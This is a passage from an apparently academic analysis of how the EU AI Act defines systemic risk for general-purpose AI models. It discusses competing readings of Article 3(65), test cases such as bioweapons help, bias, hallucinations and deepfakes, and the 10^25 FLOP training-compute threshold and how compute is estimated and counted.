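Article 52(2) partly supports them. A provider that notifies the European Commission of its model may argue that the model's specific characteristics mean that it "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks. The Commission's guidelines accept that a model with high-impact capabilities may pose none. But they reject the example of the near-perfect safeguards. In the Commission's view, a model with strong safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to control, and the safeguards count only towards the provider's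 duty to mitigate those risks. Similarly, a chemical plant with an excellent sprinkler system still stores flammable material and still needs inspections.

In the Commission's view, a model is classified by its capabilities but can be removed from the class if it poses no systemic risk. The provider must show that the presumption should not apply, and its duties continue until the Commission informs it that it has accepted its arguments. This interpretation fits the word "exceptionally" better than one that requires proof of systemic risk for every model. Carey's view that the Act uses systemic risk as a stand-in for uncertainty also helps explain it. If nobody knows what a new model can do, a law that required proof of a particular risk would often apply too late.

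It is hard to think of a model that would qualify for the exception, and the guidelines give no example of one that has high-impact capabilities but poses no systemic risk. One candidate is a model whose provider removed all dangerous biology from the training data. The Commission might call this a mitigation, which does not count towards the exception. But the guidelines list data curation among the facts relevant to what a model can do, so the provider could argue that its model never acquired the capability.

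Under Article 3(65), a model without high-impact capabilities cannot pose systemic risk, because the risk must be specific to those capabilities. Reach is one way for such a risk to have an impact on the market. Recital 111, however, mentions "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach" as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of answers to common questions, likewise includes models below the state of the art that may pose systemic risks through reach, scalability or scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and carry out longer tasks).

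This leaves a gap for models that the Commission designates because of their impact. Such a model belongs to the class under Article 51, so Article 55 requires its provider to assess systemic risks. But if the model lacks high-impact capabilities, then on a strict reading of Article 3(65) there are no systemic risks to assess. A court would probably avoid this result by reading the definition more loosely than its wording allows.

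### The moving target

Because Article 3(64) compares models with each other, a model's legal position can change even if the model doesn't. Suppose a company released a model in 2025 that was as capable as any rival, and by 2027 newer models are far ahead of it. The older model has the same customers and still answers the same dangerous questions, but its capabilities no longer match those of the most advanced models.

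The level reading of "specific to" makes the problem worse, because the 2025 model is now in the group that regulators compare newer models with. In the earlier example, frontier models added 10 expected deaths a year and older models added 0.1. If older models reach 10 and frontier models rise to 12, the difference is small and the risk may no longer be systemic. Every model would then be about as dangerous as frontier models used to be, but fewer providers would have a duty to address the risk.

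Hacker and colleagues call these dynamics perverse. They add that the definition would become vague if progress slowed, because many models would then be about equally capable and nobody could tell which were the most advanced. The DSA has no equivalent problem, because a very large platform keeps its status when a competitor launches a more modern service, provided it still has enough users.

In its 2024 answers, the European Commission says that the class may change because the state of the art evolves and society may adapt to more advanced models. It adds that the newest models may pose novel risks. The argument from adaptation is stronger for some dangers than for others. If models become good at finding flaws in widely used software, the software's makers can use the same models to find and repair them, so the capability may be less dangerous after a few years. Society cannot protect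 itself against a new pathogen as quickly, so help with making one may be just as dangerous once every model can give it.

In practice, a model does not automatically leave the class when a better one appears. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities above a fixed amount of training compute, and a newer model does not change how much compute went into an older one. The European Commission also says in its guidelines that it compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. The changing standard therefore matters most for new models. A company that in 2027 trains a model as capable as the leaders of 2025 can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, even if its training compute is above the threshold. The providers of two equally capable models could then have different duties because they released them two years apart. The Commission could still designate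 the newer model if its impact were large enough.

### Four test cases

The disputes over "specific to" and "Union market" have different consequences for different harms. The table applies each reading to four cases.

| Case | Category reading | Level reading | Capability reading | Narrow "market" | Broad "market" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Only if the category is narrow | Yes, if frontier models help much more | Yes | Yes | Yes |
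| Large-scale discrimination | No | Disputed | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Hallucinations | No | Only if people act on errors much more often | Yes | Depends on the errors | Yes, at scale |
| Sexualised deepfakes from older image models | No | Probably not | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |

Older models can explain a good deal of biology, so a broad category such as "help with biological weapons" is not exclusive to frontier models. A narrower category, such as "help that lets someone without training complete every step", might be. The category reading therefore depends on how finely a lawyer divides the risks, and with fine enough divisions it gives much the same results as the level reading. Hacker and colleagues use this kind of danger to illustrate the level reading. They consider the risk systemic if frontier models give attackers significantly more help than older ones. An epidemic would close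 businesses and borders, so it would affect the "Union market" under either reading of that term.

**Large-scale discrimination.** Recital 110 names harmful bias and discrimination, but models of every generation have shown bias, so this risk fails on the category reading. On the level reading, the result depends on evidence that Hacker and colleagues call mixed. Research by the AI company Anthropic found that larger models trained on human or AI feedback show less of certain explicit biases. Other work found that implicit bias, which appears in associations rather than open statements, increases with size in the GPT and Llama model families. A large comparison found that bias varies with the model and the context, and that greater size does not guarantee fairness.

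Hacker and colleagues nevertheless conclude that discrimination at scale is a systemic risk under the Act. They argue that companies use the most advanced models more widely, that people trust them more, and that their remaining biases are subtle. Only part of this argument fits the definition. Wide use concerns a model's reach, but the definition requires the risk to be specific to capabilities. A cheaper, less capable model may also screen more job applications than the best one. The argument from trust is better, since people may trust a model more because of what it can do.

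Hacker and colleagues point to economic effects of discrimination that would satisfy even the narrow reading of the market clause. Biased hiring keeps workers out of the jobs that suit them best, and biased credit scoring keeps capital from people who could use it. On the broad reading, a significant violation of the right to equal treatment is enough. The capability reading easily covers discrimination, since discrimination arises from ordinary abilities such as ranking and summarising text.

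**Hallucinations.** A hallucination is a false or misleading statement that a model presents as fact. Older models hallucinate too, so the category reading excludes the risk. The level reading seems to exclude it even more clearly, because models tend to hallucinate less as they improve. Hacker and colleagues cite a study that found hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4, two OpenAI models that have since been replaced.

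The risk depends on how often people act on a model's errors as well as on how often it makes them. A more capable model may write more convincingly and attach sources that look correct, so that people act on its errors more often. At the rates above, the older model makes 40 errors per 100 answers and the newer one makes 29. If readers act on 5% of the older model's errors and 10% of the newer model's (both invented figures), the harmful errors rise from 2 to 2.9 per 100 answers. The newer model is riskier if the share of its errors that people act on is more than about 1.38 times the older model's share (40 ÷ 29), and the ratio would have to be much higher for a marked difference. Hacker and colleagues, however, see only a "narrow road" to including hallucinations.

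The capability reading includes hallucinations because they come with the ability to produce text. But both readings of "Union market" require a significant impact, which isolated errors do not have. Hacker and colleagues mention a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely linked to the murder of children. The error was very serious for him, but they do not consider such a case systemic if it remains exceptional. If false statements became common enough to damage trust in courts or public information, the broad reading would cover the harm, while the narrow one would cover it only if it had an economic effect. The Act's other rules leave some of these harms uncovered, since many chatbots fall outside the high-risk uses for which it requires risk management.

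**Sexualised deepfakes from older image models.** People use image models to create realistic nude pictures of real people without their consent, and Hacker and colleagues cite cases involving models well behind the frontier. The category reading excludes this risk because older models already pose it. The level reading probably excludes it too, because older models' images are good enough to humiliate someone, even if newer models may produce more realistic ones. Hacker and colleagues also cite xAI's chatbot Grok, which produced such images at scale on the social network X, but that scale came largely from the chatbot's link to the platform.

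On the capability reading, the risk is systemic because the most advanced models can generate images. Applied consistently, this reading would also put the older models and almost every other image generator in the class, since they have the same ability. That is hard to reconcile with a rule about the most advanced models. These images violate dignity and privacy, so they clearly fall within the broad reading of the market clause, but their economic effect may be too small for the narrow one.

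Some of the models may not be general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model that generates images from text can count as one, but a model that can only fill in missing parts of images does not. A tool that replaces the clothes in a photograph may need little more than the ability to fill in missing parts.

The European Parliament and Council instead addressed these images through the ninth prohibition, which they added to the Act in 2026. It covers systems made to produce such images, and systems that lack adequate safeguards and for which such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, regardless of how the underlying model ranks in capability. But the ban applies to systems, so a company that publishes only the weights of an older image model, without an application for using it, may fall outside both the ban and Article 55.

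## Why a precise definition is hard to write

Carey points out that the AI Act never defines "high risk" for systems and instead lists the products and uses that qualify. The legislature could not write a similar list for general-purpose models. Better drafting could have removed some of the ambiguities in Article 3(65), but others come from the nature of the models and from how little anyone knows about their large-scale effects.

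### The missing intended purpose

EU product law usually starts from what a product is for. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, give the example of geotextiles, synthetic fabrics that builders use to drain or reinforce the ground. Manufacturers must follow one European standard if they sell the fabric for roads and another if they sell it for dams. Purpose also matters in sales law. A French court cancelled the sale of a pony that was two centimetres taller than advertised because the buyer wanted it for competitions with a height limit.

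The rules for high-risk AI systems work similarly. The maker of the recruitment tool can test it on CVs from equally qualified men and women, but the company that trained the underlying model doesn't know which products its customers will build or whom they will use them on. Boine and Rolnick argue that the high-risk requirements assume a system is built for a purpose already chosen, whereas people find uses for a general-purpose model after it exists. OpenAI did not intentionally train GPT-4 to play chess, but the model could play, though badly. Researchers have also used a language model to reproduce the scores of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants in the United States will reoffend.

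The problem predates ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with no particular purpose, in June 2020, ten months before the Commission proposed the Act. In November 2021 the Council suggested an amendment under which general-purpose systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose".

But a law can classify a product by its properties instead of its purpose. EU chemicals law does this with hazardous substances, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. A substance belongs to the most severe category for poisoning by mouth if a dose of 5 milligrams or less per kilogram of body weight would kill half the test animals. The AI Act's "high-impact capabilities" are meant to be a similar basis for classifying AI models. Classifying by purpose was never a complete safeguard. Boine and Rolnick describe a drug-discovery model that produced 40,000 possible chemical weapons after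 researchers reversed the way it treated toxicity.

Because a general-purpose model has no set purpose, regulators cannot define its systemic risk by listing uses, but they could still base a definition on capabilities. Such a definition is harder to write for models than for poisons. Toxicologists have a standard measure of a lethal dose, while a general-purpose model has many capabilities, and its developer may discover some only after release.

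### Carey's blind spot

The risk from a model also depends on the system around it. Suppose a model gives useful help in response to 1 in 100 dangerous requests. One company adds a filter that blocks 99% of these helpful answers, so a request succeeds 1 time in 10,000. Another company lets the model try each task 100 times and check the results. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The second system is more than 6,000 times as likely to help with a dangerous request, even though both use the same model.

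The Act nevertheless requires the model's provider to assess systemic risk, under what the think tank CERRE (2025) calls a "parallel regime" for models.

Carey sees a blind spot between this regime and the rules for systems. A system built on a model with systemic risk may cause large-scale harm, but its provider has only transparency duties unless its use is on the high-risk list. If the homework helper gave five million pupils slanted answers about recent history, the Act would not require its maker to assess how the answers affected their political views. The high-risk list also leaves out tools that help lawyers research the law, though it includes such tools for judges. Boine and Rolnick mention lawyers whose chatbot supplied them with invented court cases.

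Carey warns that companies could exploit this gap by putting powerful models into products that count as minimal risk. In a related objection, Khutsishvili (2025) argues in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* that the Act treats systemic risk mainly as a technical property of models. In her view, the Act therefore encourages technical compliance while neglecting the institutions and settings that determine whether harm occurs.

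The gap is real but narrower than Carey suggests. Article 55 covers risks from a model's use, so the model's provider can't ignore slanted answers merely because pupils receive them through another company's product. But the provider may know little about the helper's instructions, users or complaints. It knows much more if it makes the product itself. Carey also claims that any system containing a systemically risky model necessarily carries the same risk, but a system can remove most of it, as the filter in the example does.

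Carey notes that extending the duties to downstream companies could overburden small businesses and spread risk management among so many of them that it becomes hard to maintain. A small company that adapts a model for homework help is also poorly equipped to test it for biological weapons risks.

### The lack of past cases

Khutsishvili traces the Act's definition of risk to legal and actuarial traditions that assume people can foresee harms and reasonably assign them probabilities. A motor insurer can do this because it has records of many thousands of accidents. Carey contrasts well-documented financial crises with the risks of general-purpose models, which are "speculative, diffuse" and closely tied to their social setting.

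A regulator can learn very little from a short record without disasters. If the yearly chance of a certain disaster is p, the chance of four years without one is (1 − p)⁴, which falls to 5% when p is about 53%. At the usual 95% confidence level, four disaster-free years therefore rule out only a yearly chance above about 53%. Ruling out a chance above 1 in 1,000 would take almost 3,000 disaster-free years, and the calculation assumes that models stay the same throughout. Nobody could have estimated the one-in-1,000 chance of a deadly attack in the earlier example by counting past attacks.

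Engineers also estimate rare risks by dividing an accident into steps, estimating the probability of each and combining the results. In 1975 a US government study used this method to put the chance that a nuclear reactor's core would melt at about 1 in 20,000 a year. Four years later a core partly melted at Three Mile Island, when all US power reactors together had run for well under 1,000 reactor-years. One accident is a reason for caution about the estimate, though it does not refute it. Carey quotes the sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote that nuclear power had not yet been in use long enough for its dangers to show.

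The same method can be applied to a model that helps with weapons. A test may show how much the model improves a novice's chances at one step, but it cannot show how many people would try or whether the police would stop them, so the final figure still depends largely on judgement.

Common harms are easier to measure than catastrophes. Researchers can, for example, send thousands of matched CVs through a recruitment tool and measure its bias directly. They can often measure discrimination or false statements this way without a record of past incidents, but without such a record they have little basis for assigning precise probabilities to catastrophes.

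### The convergence problem

Even with plenty of data, researchers may disagree about the size of a risk because their disciplines model it in incompatible ways. Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario call this the "convergence problem".

Suppose three campaigns use a model to interfere in an election. The first reaches 100,000 voters and changes the minds of 2,000. The second reaches ten million and changes almost no votes, but leaves half a million people doubting that the count was honest. The third gives 500 voters the wrong polling date, and they lose their chance to vote. A psychologist who studies persuasion might consider the first campaign the most serious. A researcher who studies the spread of information might choose the second, and a human rights lawyer the third. They could agree on every number and still rank the campaigns differently, because each measures a different kind of harm.

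Marsh and Loi, writing about the DSA in *A Dual Track Approach to Systemic Risks*, do not expect research to reach a clear consensus on topics such as election interference or freedom of expression. They also warn that if regulators required one method, platforms and researchers might work to improve the metric rather than the outcome.

One proposal would standardise how regulators judge companies' risk assessments but leave open how researchers study systemic risk. Researchers would use many methods and a broad notion of systemic risk, while public bodies collected the results and judged their quality. Regulators would decide whether a company's assessment was good enough by comparing it with that body of work. The company could choose its method but would have to justify it against the alternatives, and outsiders could challenge its conclusions.

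This could work without an agreed definition of harm to elections, but someone would still have to decide what counts as "good enough". It would also be harder to apply to the AI Act, because the Act's chapter on models gives outside researchers no right to the data they would need. The convergence problem is less serious for some other risks. Security researchers may disagree about the cost of a cyberattack, but they can usually agree on whether the attack broke into the target computer.

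### A taxonomy of thirteen risks

Researchers discuss a very wide range of harms. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviews how the academic literature describes large-scale risks from AI.

They tested two sets of search terms in three databases, Web of Science, Scopus and MyHein. The first set allowed words such as "systemic" and "risk" to appear separately, and 13.4% of the sampled results were relevant. The second required phrases such as "systemic risk" or "societal harm", and 24.8% were relevant, so they used that set. It returned 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts, which left 112 documents, and a closer check reduced these to 86.

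The team drew up 13 categories of risk from those documents. The last column below compares them with the harms the Act names.

| Category | What it covers | Named in Article 3(65) or Recital 110? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | AI that acts against human interests | Yes |
| Democracy | Damage to democratic processes and public trust | Yes |
| Discrimination | Large-scale bias and inequality | Yes |
| Economy | Job losses, financial instability, unequal wealth | Partly |
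| Environment | Climate change and pollution | No |
| Fundamental rights | Large-scale violations of rights | Yes |
| Governance | Failures of regulation and oversight | No |
| Harms to non-humans | Harm to animals, and AI that can suffer | No |
| Information | Distortion of communication and public knowledge | Yes |
| Irreversible change | Lasting damage to social structures and relationships | No |
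| Power | Concentrated military, economic or political power | No |
| Security | Cyberwarfare, arms races and international instability | Partly |
| Warfare | More effective weapons of mass destruction, or failures in them | Yes |

The Act's reference to "society as a whole" could cover several of the categories marked "no". *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) uses much broader categories, sorting the Act's own examples into four groups: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, serious risks to public health and safety, and harmful bias.

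Uuk and colleagues also list 50 sources of risk. Some are features of models, such as opacity or the ability to persuade. Others lie outside the models, such as competition between developers, advertising-based business models, and people's tendency to trust machines too much. A definition tied to the capabilities of models fits the sources within models better than those outside them.

The study documents what academics discuss and does not assess whether any of the risks is plausible. Its stated limitations are that it searched few databases, chose keywords after a brief and unstructured reading, included work without peer review, and built this first version of the taxonomy from a rapid review of the documents. The search terms also broadened the results by including "existential risk" and "catastrophic harm", so a paper about human extinction could qualify without mentioning systemic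 risk. The 13 categories are therefore good evidence that researchers worry about many different large-scale harms, but weaker evidence that they use "systemic risk" in 13 senses. The review also did not test whether each harm is specific to the most advanced models, which Article 3(65) requires of a systemic risk.

According to Uuk and colleagues, systemic risks usually build up gradually, as climate change does, and often have several causes. A regulator would therefore struggle to measure how much one model contributed to a decline in public trust.

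### Uncertainty as a permanent part of the law

Carey argues that the Act makes these uncertainties a stable part of the law instead of resolving them. The legislature did not know what general-purpose models would do, so it used systemic risk as a flexible category for others to fill in. Courts and regulators must now find experts to tell them what the category contains, and the Act leaves much of the detail to providers.

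One difficulty is that a precise definition may turn a provisional scientific view into law. Carey gives the example of EU rules on the mesh size of fishing nets, which were meant to let small fish escape so that stocks could recover. Scientists later questioned the practice of catching the larger fish, because it left behind a poorer genetic stock. Carey sees the same danger for AI models, about which the science is much less settled.

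The other part concerns the form of the law. Carey draws on the legal scholar Julia Black, who describes a paradox in risk-based regulation. Under detailed rules, companies know what to do but regulators can't respond to surprises, while open rules let regulators respond but leave companies unable to predict what regulators will require. Carey thinks the Act has both problems, because its thresholds are rigid and its central concept is open. Carey also thinks the power to revise the thresholds postpones the real decision about which risks matter, but still considers regulation of these models essential.

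The diagnosis is persuasive for the first years of the law, but Carey doesn't show that the uncertainty must last. Open terms such as "reasonable care" were also uncertain until courts had applied them to many cases, and a ruling on what careful drivers do remains useful for decades. Courts may find it harder to settle the Act's definition in this way because it compares models with the most advanced ones, so a ruling on which risks were specific to the leading models of 2026 may be out of date two years later.

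### Open standards and fixed rules

Lawyers distinguish rules, which settle in advance what is allowed, from standards, which leave more of the decision until a case arises. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a safe speed is a standard. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so rules make the most sense when similar cases come up often.

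For example, a rule might cost €100,000 to write and €1,000 to apply to each case, while a standard costs €10,000 to write and €5,000 to apply. The rule is then cheaper in total once there are at least 23 cases. But if changes in technology force the legislature to rewrite the rule every ten cases, the rule never becomes cheaper. This is a good argument for open wording in a law that covers few models, each different from the last.

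The first draft of the Act shows the danger of fixed categories, since none of them suited ChatGPT. Khutsishvili proposes treating the categories as provisional and revising them regularly with the help of multidisciplinary monitoring bodies. *LLMs meet the AI Act* warns of the opposite danger, that legislators will amend the law too often to keep up with technical advances, and recommends ways to avoid this. An open standard is a compromise, because regulators can change how they apply it without changing the law.

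Other EU laws also leave key risk terms open. According to ISD's *Bridging Policy and Research under the DSA* (2026), the DSA deliberately leaves its category of systemic risks open. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to assess uses of personal data that are likely to pose a "high risk" to people, without defining that term. Data protection authorities later made the term workable without an amendment by publishing nine criteria, such as whether the use is large in scale or involves vulnerable people. They advised that a use meeting two of the criteria will usually need an assessment.

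Carey points out that the comparison with the GDPR is limited, because under the GDPR the level of risk affects what a company must do, but not whether the law applies to it. Under the AI Act, risk also determines who is regulated. Uncertainty about who is regulated is a bigger problem, because a developer needs to know before training a model whether it will have to pay for the extra tests and security. This favours a fixed rule for deciding which models are covered, even if the duties themselves are defined less precisely.

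Open-ended duties are also harder to enforce. Fines require intent or negligence, so a provider that missed a risk could argue that its reading of the definition was reasonable. This protects companies from fines for failing to guess what the law meant, but it weakens the duty, especially where the definition is unclear.

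## Training compute as a threshold

The Act's chapter on general-purpose models has one fixed rule for deciding which models have systemic risk. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) in total. A floating-point operation is one calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used to train models, can do at most about 989 trillion of them a second. At half that speed, one chip would take about 640 years to reach 10²⁵, and 10,000 chips would take a little over three weeks.

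### Notification and rebuttal

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Providers usually know early, because they reserve the chips for a large training run well in advance. The European Commission's guidelines therefore expect a provider to estimate the total compute before the run starts and to notify then if the estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider with a lower estimate must keep checking. If a company plans to use 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and later decides to use another 2 × 10²⁴ for further training, the total rises to 1.1 × 10²⁵, and the two weeks start when it makes that decision.

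The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider arrived at it. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the provider.

The provider can use the same notification to argue that its model does not belong in the class. According to the guidelines, the Commission considers whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question and how far the model is above the threshold. A provider whose model was trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations therefore has an easier case than one whose model was trained with 10²⁶. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the provider must notify it again when the facts behind the decision change substantially.

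A model below the presumption's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP still belongs to the class if it has high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can also designate it using the criteria in Annex XIII. But under the guidelines, a company currently has to notify the Commission only if its model crosses the compute threshold or if it modifies a systemic-risk model heavily enough. A company could therefore match the best models with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and have all the duties of Article 55 without having to tell the Commission that its model exists.

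### Estimating the total

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training text. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

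Two models from Meta fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | 6 × P × D | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No |

The formula assumes that every parameter is used for every token. Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters at a time. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, 37 billion parameters give 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the threshold. Mistakenly using all 671 billion would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about six times the threshold.

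Providers can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved, known as utilisation. Utilisation is the hardest of these to know. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of models for "sovereign AI", puts the larger model at 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a twentieth of the threshold. Its estimate uses separate utilisation figures for each stage of training, and is about 2.2 times what a uniform assumption of 30% would have given. For a developer much closer to 10²⁵ FLOP, the choice of assumption could determine whether the model crosses the threshold.

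The European Commission lets providers estimate training compute with any method they believe is accurate to within 30%. If a provider reports 8 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the true total may be as high as 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold.

### What providers must count

The Act refers to "cumulative" computation, and its preamble mentions pre-training (the long first phase in which a model learns from a very large body of text), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (later training on narrower material). The European Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but it makes several exceptions.

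| Counts towards the total | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other training that changes the model's parameters | Testing the model, including attempts to make it misbehave |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including samples the provider discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training of other models whose parameters the provider merges into this one or starts from | Training of a "parent" model from which this one learns by distillation |
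| | Training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training |
| | Experiments that contribute only by teaching the researchers something |

All operations count equally, even if the developer saves time and electricity by using less precise numbers.

The exception for parent models matters most. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate the answers of a larger one. A company might use Llama 3.1 405B to generate one trillion tokens of private training text. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this uses 2 × 405 billion × 1 trillion, or about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes another 7 × 10²³ FLOP. The company would report a total of 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a sixth of the threshold, although part of the small model's ability comes from the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to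 train the larger one.

The practical reason for the exception is that many developers train models on the output of other companies' models and often do not know how much compute those companies used. But the exception also covers a parent model that the provider trained itself, where this reason does not apply.

### Models that another company modifies

Many companies adapt a model that somebody else trained. The European Commission considers such a company the provider of a new model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold for a significant change is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

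If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. The 10²³ figure comes from the Commission's rule of thumb that a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text.

Under this rule, a company that adapts Llama 3 70B becomes the provider of the result once it has used more than 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If it uses 4 × 10²⁴, the guidelines' rule on existing parameters suggests that it must also count Meta's 6.3 × 10²⁴. The total would then be 1.03 × 10²⁵, and the Act would presume that the adapted model has high-impact capabilities. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original compute is about 1.3 × 10²⁵. A company could therefore modify this model using more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold for systemic risk, and still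 not become a provider under the one-third rule.

The European Commission defends a relative threshold by arguing that the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. It also concedes that few modifications currently meet it. If a modification does meet the threshold and the original model has systemic risk, the modified model has systemic risk too, and the company that modified it must notify the Commission. This rule applies only to companies other than the original provider. If the original provider keeps training its model, the Commission treats every later version as the same model and adds the extra compute to the total.

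### The advantages of compute

The main advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas a capability evaluation needs a model to test. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is the most suitable measure for identifying general-purpose models that deserve further scrutiny, because it correlates with capabilities and risks, is quantifiable, and can be checked by outsiders. They defend it as a first filter, to be followed by tests that allow a more detailed judgement.

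*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, adds that training costs rise with compute. A compute threshold therefore applies mainly to companies that can afford the extra duties. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per chip, 10²⁵ FLOP on H100 chips running at half their peak speed costs about $11 million. That figure excludes failed runs, staff and data, so a company that can train such a model can probably also pay for safety tests.

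Outsiders can check the compute figure in principle, but little such checking happens now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that existing rules rely on figures that developers report themselves. Erben and colleagues discuss several remedies, such as comparing a provider's hardware estimate with the one from the formula, protecting whistleblowers, and monitoring large computing clusters. Comparing the estimates could expose a false figure for a run that the regulator knows about, but finding an undeclared run would require a whistleblower or cluster monitoring.

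Work by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training, indicates how strongly training compute correlates with capability. Where developers do not publish enough detail, Epoch estimates a model's compute from its scores on standard tests. For models whose compute was known, these estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. That error is fairly small on a scale where models differ by factors of thousands, but it is large near a legal threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is below the threshold, but its test scores suggested 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above it.

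### Where 10²⁵ came from

Negotiators settled on 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the leading model on the market. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that training Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced that month, took 5.0 × 10²⁵. After the agreement, the Commission said that the threshold captured GPT-4 and probably Gemini.

The legal scholar Martin Ebers claims that the figure was set to spare European firms. This is plausible given that France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for foundation models in November 2023 and proposed codes of conduct instead. France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha were promising developers, and neither is known to have had a model above 10²⁵ when the negotiators reached agreement.

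Any threshold set just below GPT-4 would have excluded European firms at that point, whatever the legislators' motive. The chosen threshold also did not exclude them for long. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large, released in February 2024, was trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its successor, released that July, with 2.1 × 10²⁵. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first model could easily be below the threshold. Still, 10²⁶ FLOP would have better served negotiators who wanted to protect Mistral. The US government had chosen that figure in October 2023 for a reporting rule, since revoked, and no model was then known to have reached it. The evidence supports Ebers on the threshold's initial effect but does not establish that legislators chose the threshold to produce that effect.

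### The weakening link with capability

A fixed number of training operations produces a more capable model each year because developers keep finding ways to use compute more efficiently. DeepSeek-V3, released less than two years after the original GPT-4, outperformed it on common benchmarks with about a sixth of the estimated training compute.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens the ones that work, has further weakened the link between training compute and capability. DeepSeek used it to turn the base version of V3 into R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. By the company's own figures, this took about 5% as many chip-hours as V3's original training. On a 2024 mathematics competition for American school students, V3 scored 39% and R1 scored 80%. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) likewise says that the extra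 training for such models may take very little compute for the improvement it brings.

This is a problem for the one-third rule, which rests on the expectation that a modification of that size brings a significant change. If another company had made R1 from V3, the modification would have used far less than a third of V3's training compute. The Commission could still call the change significant, because the rule is only indicative, but the company would have had little reason to expect that.

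Compute spent when people use a model, called inference compute, does not count toward the threshold. A model can use it to reason for longer, or to produce many answers and pick the best, as in the earlier example of the company that let its model try each task 100 times. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass takes only 10²⁴ in one that uses more compute to answer. Epoch AI does not apply its benchmark method to reasoning models because their scores may relate differently to training compute.

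One proposed remedy is to combine the two kinds of compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests a weighted sum of their logarithms:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

With equal weights, a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train and uses 10¹⁶ FLOP on a task would score the same as one that took 10²⁵ and uses 10¹⁵. The paper calls the measure imperfect. The bigger problem for a regulator is that customers often choose how much computation to use on a task, and they choose after the model is on the market. The provider could no longer calculate the score before training, and being able to do so was the main reason to use compute.

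Erben and colleagues accept that the correlation between pre-training compute and capabilities has weakened. They mention inference compute, synthetic data, and frequent updates that make it hard to tell a new model from a modified one. They still consider compute the best measure available before release, provided regulators use it to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a particular level of capability. This defence is reasonable as long as the leading models also use the most training compute. It does not help with a smaller model with one dangerous skill, such as finding flaws in software.

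CERRE raises a different objection, that one-dimensional compute thresholds depart significantly from the technologically neutral approach the Act began with in its definition of AI systems. A neutral rule would apply equally to models with the same abilities, however their developers built them. Under Article 51(2), a developer that relies on large training runs has to notify the Commission, while one that reaches the same result through distillation may not have to.

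### How many models exceed the threshold

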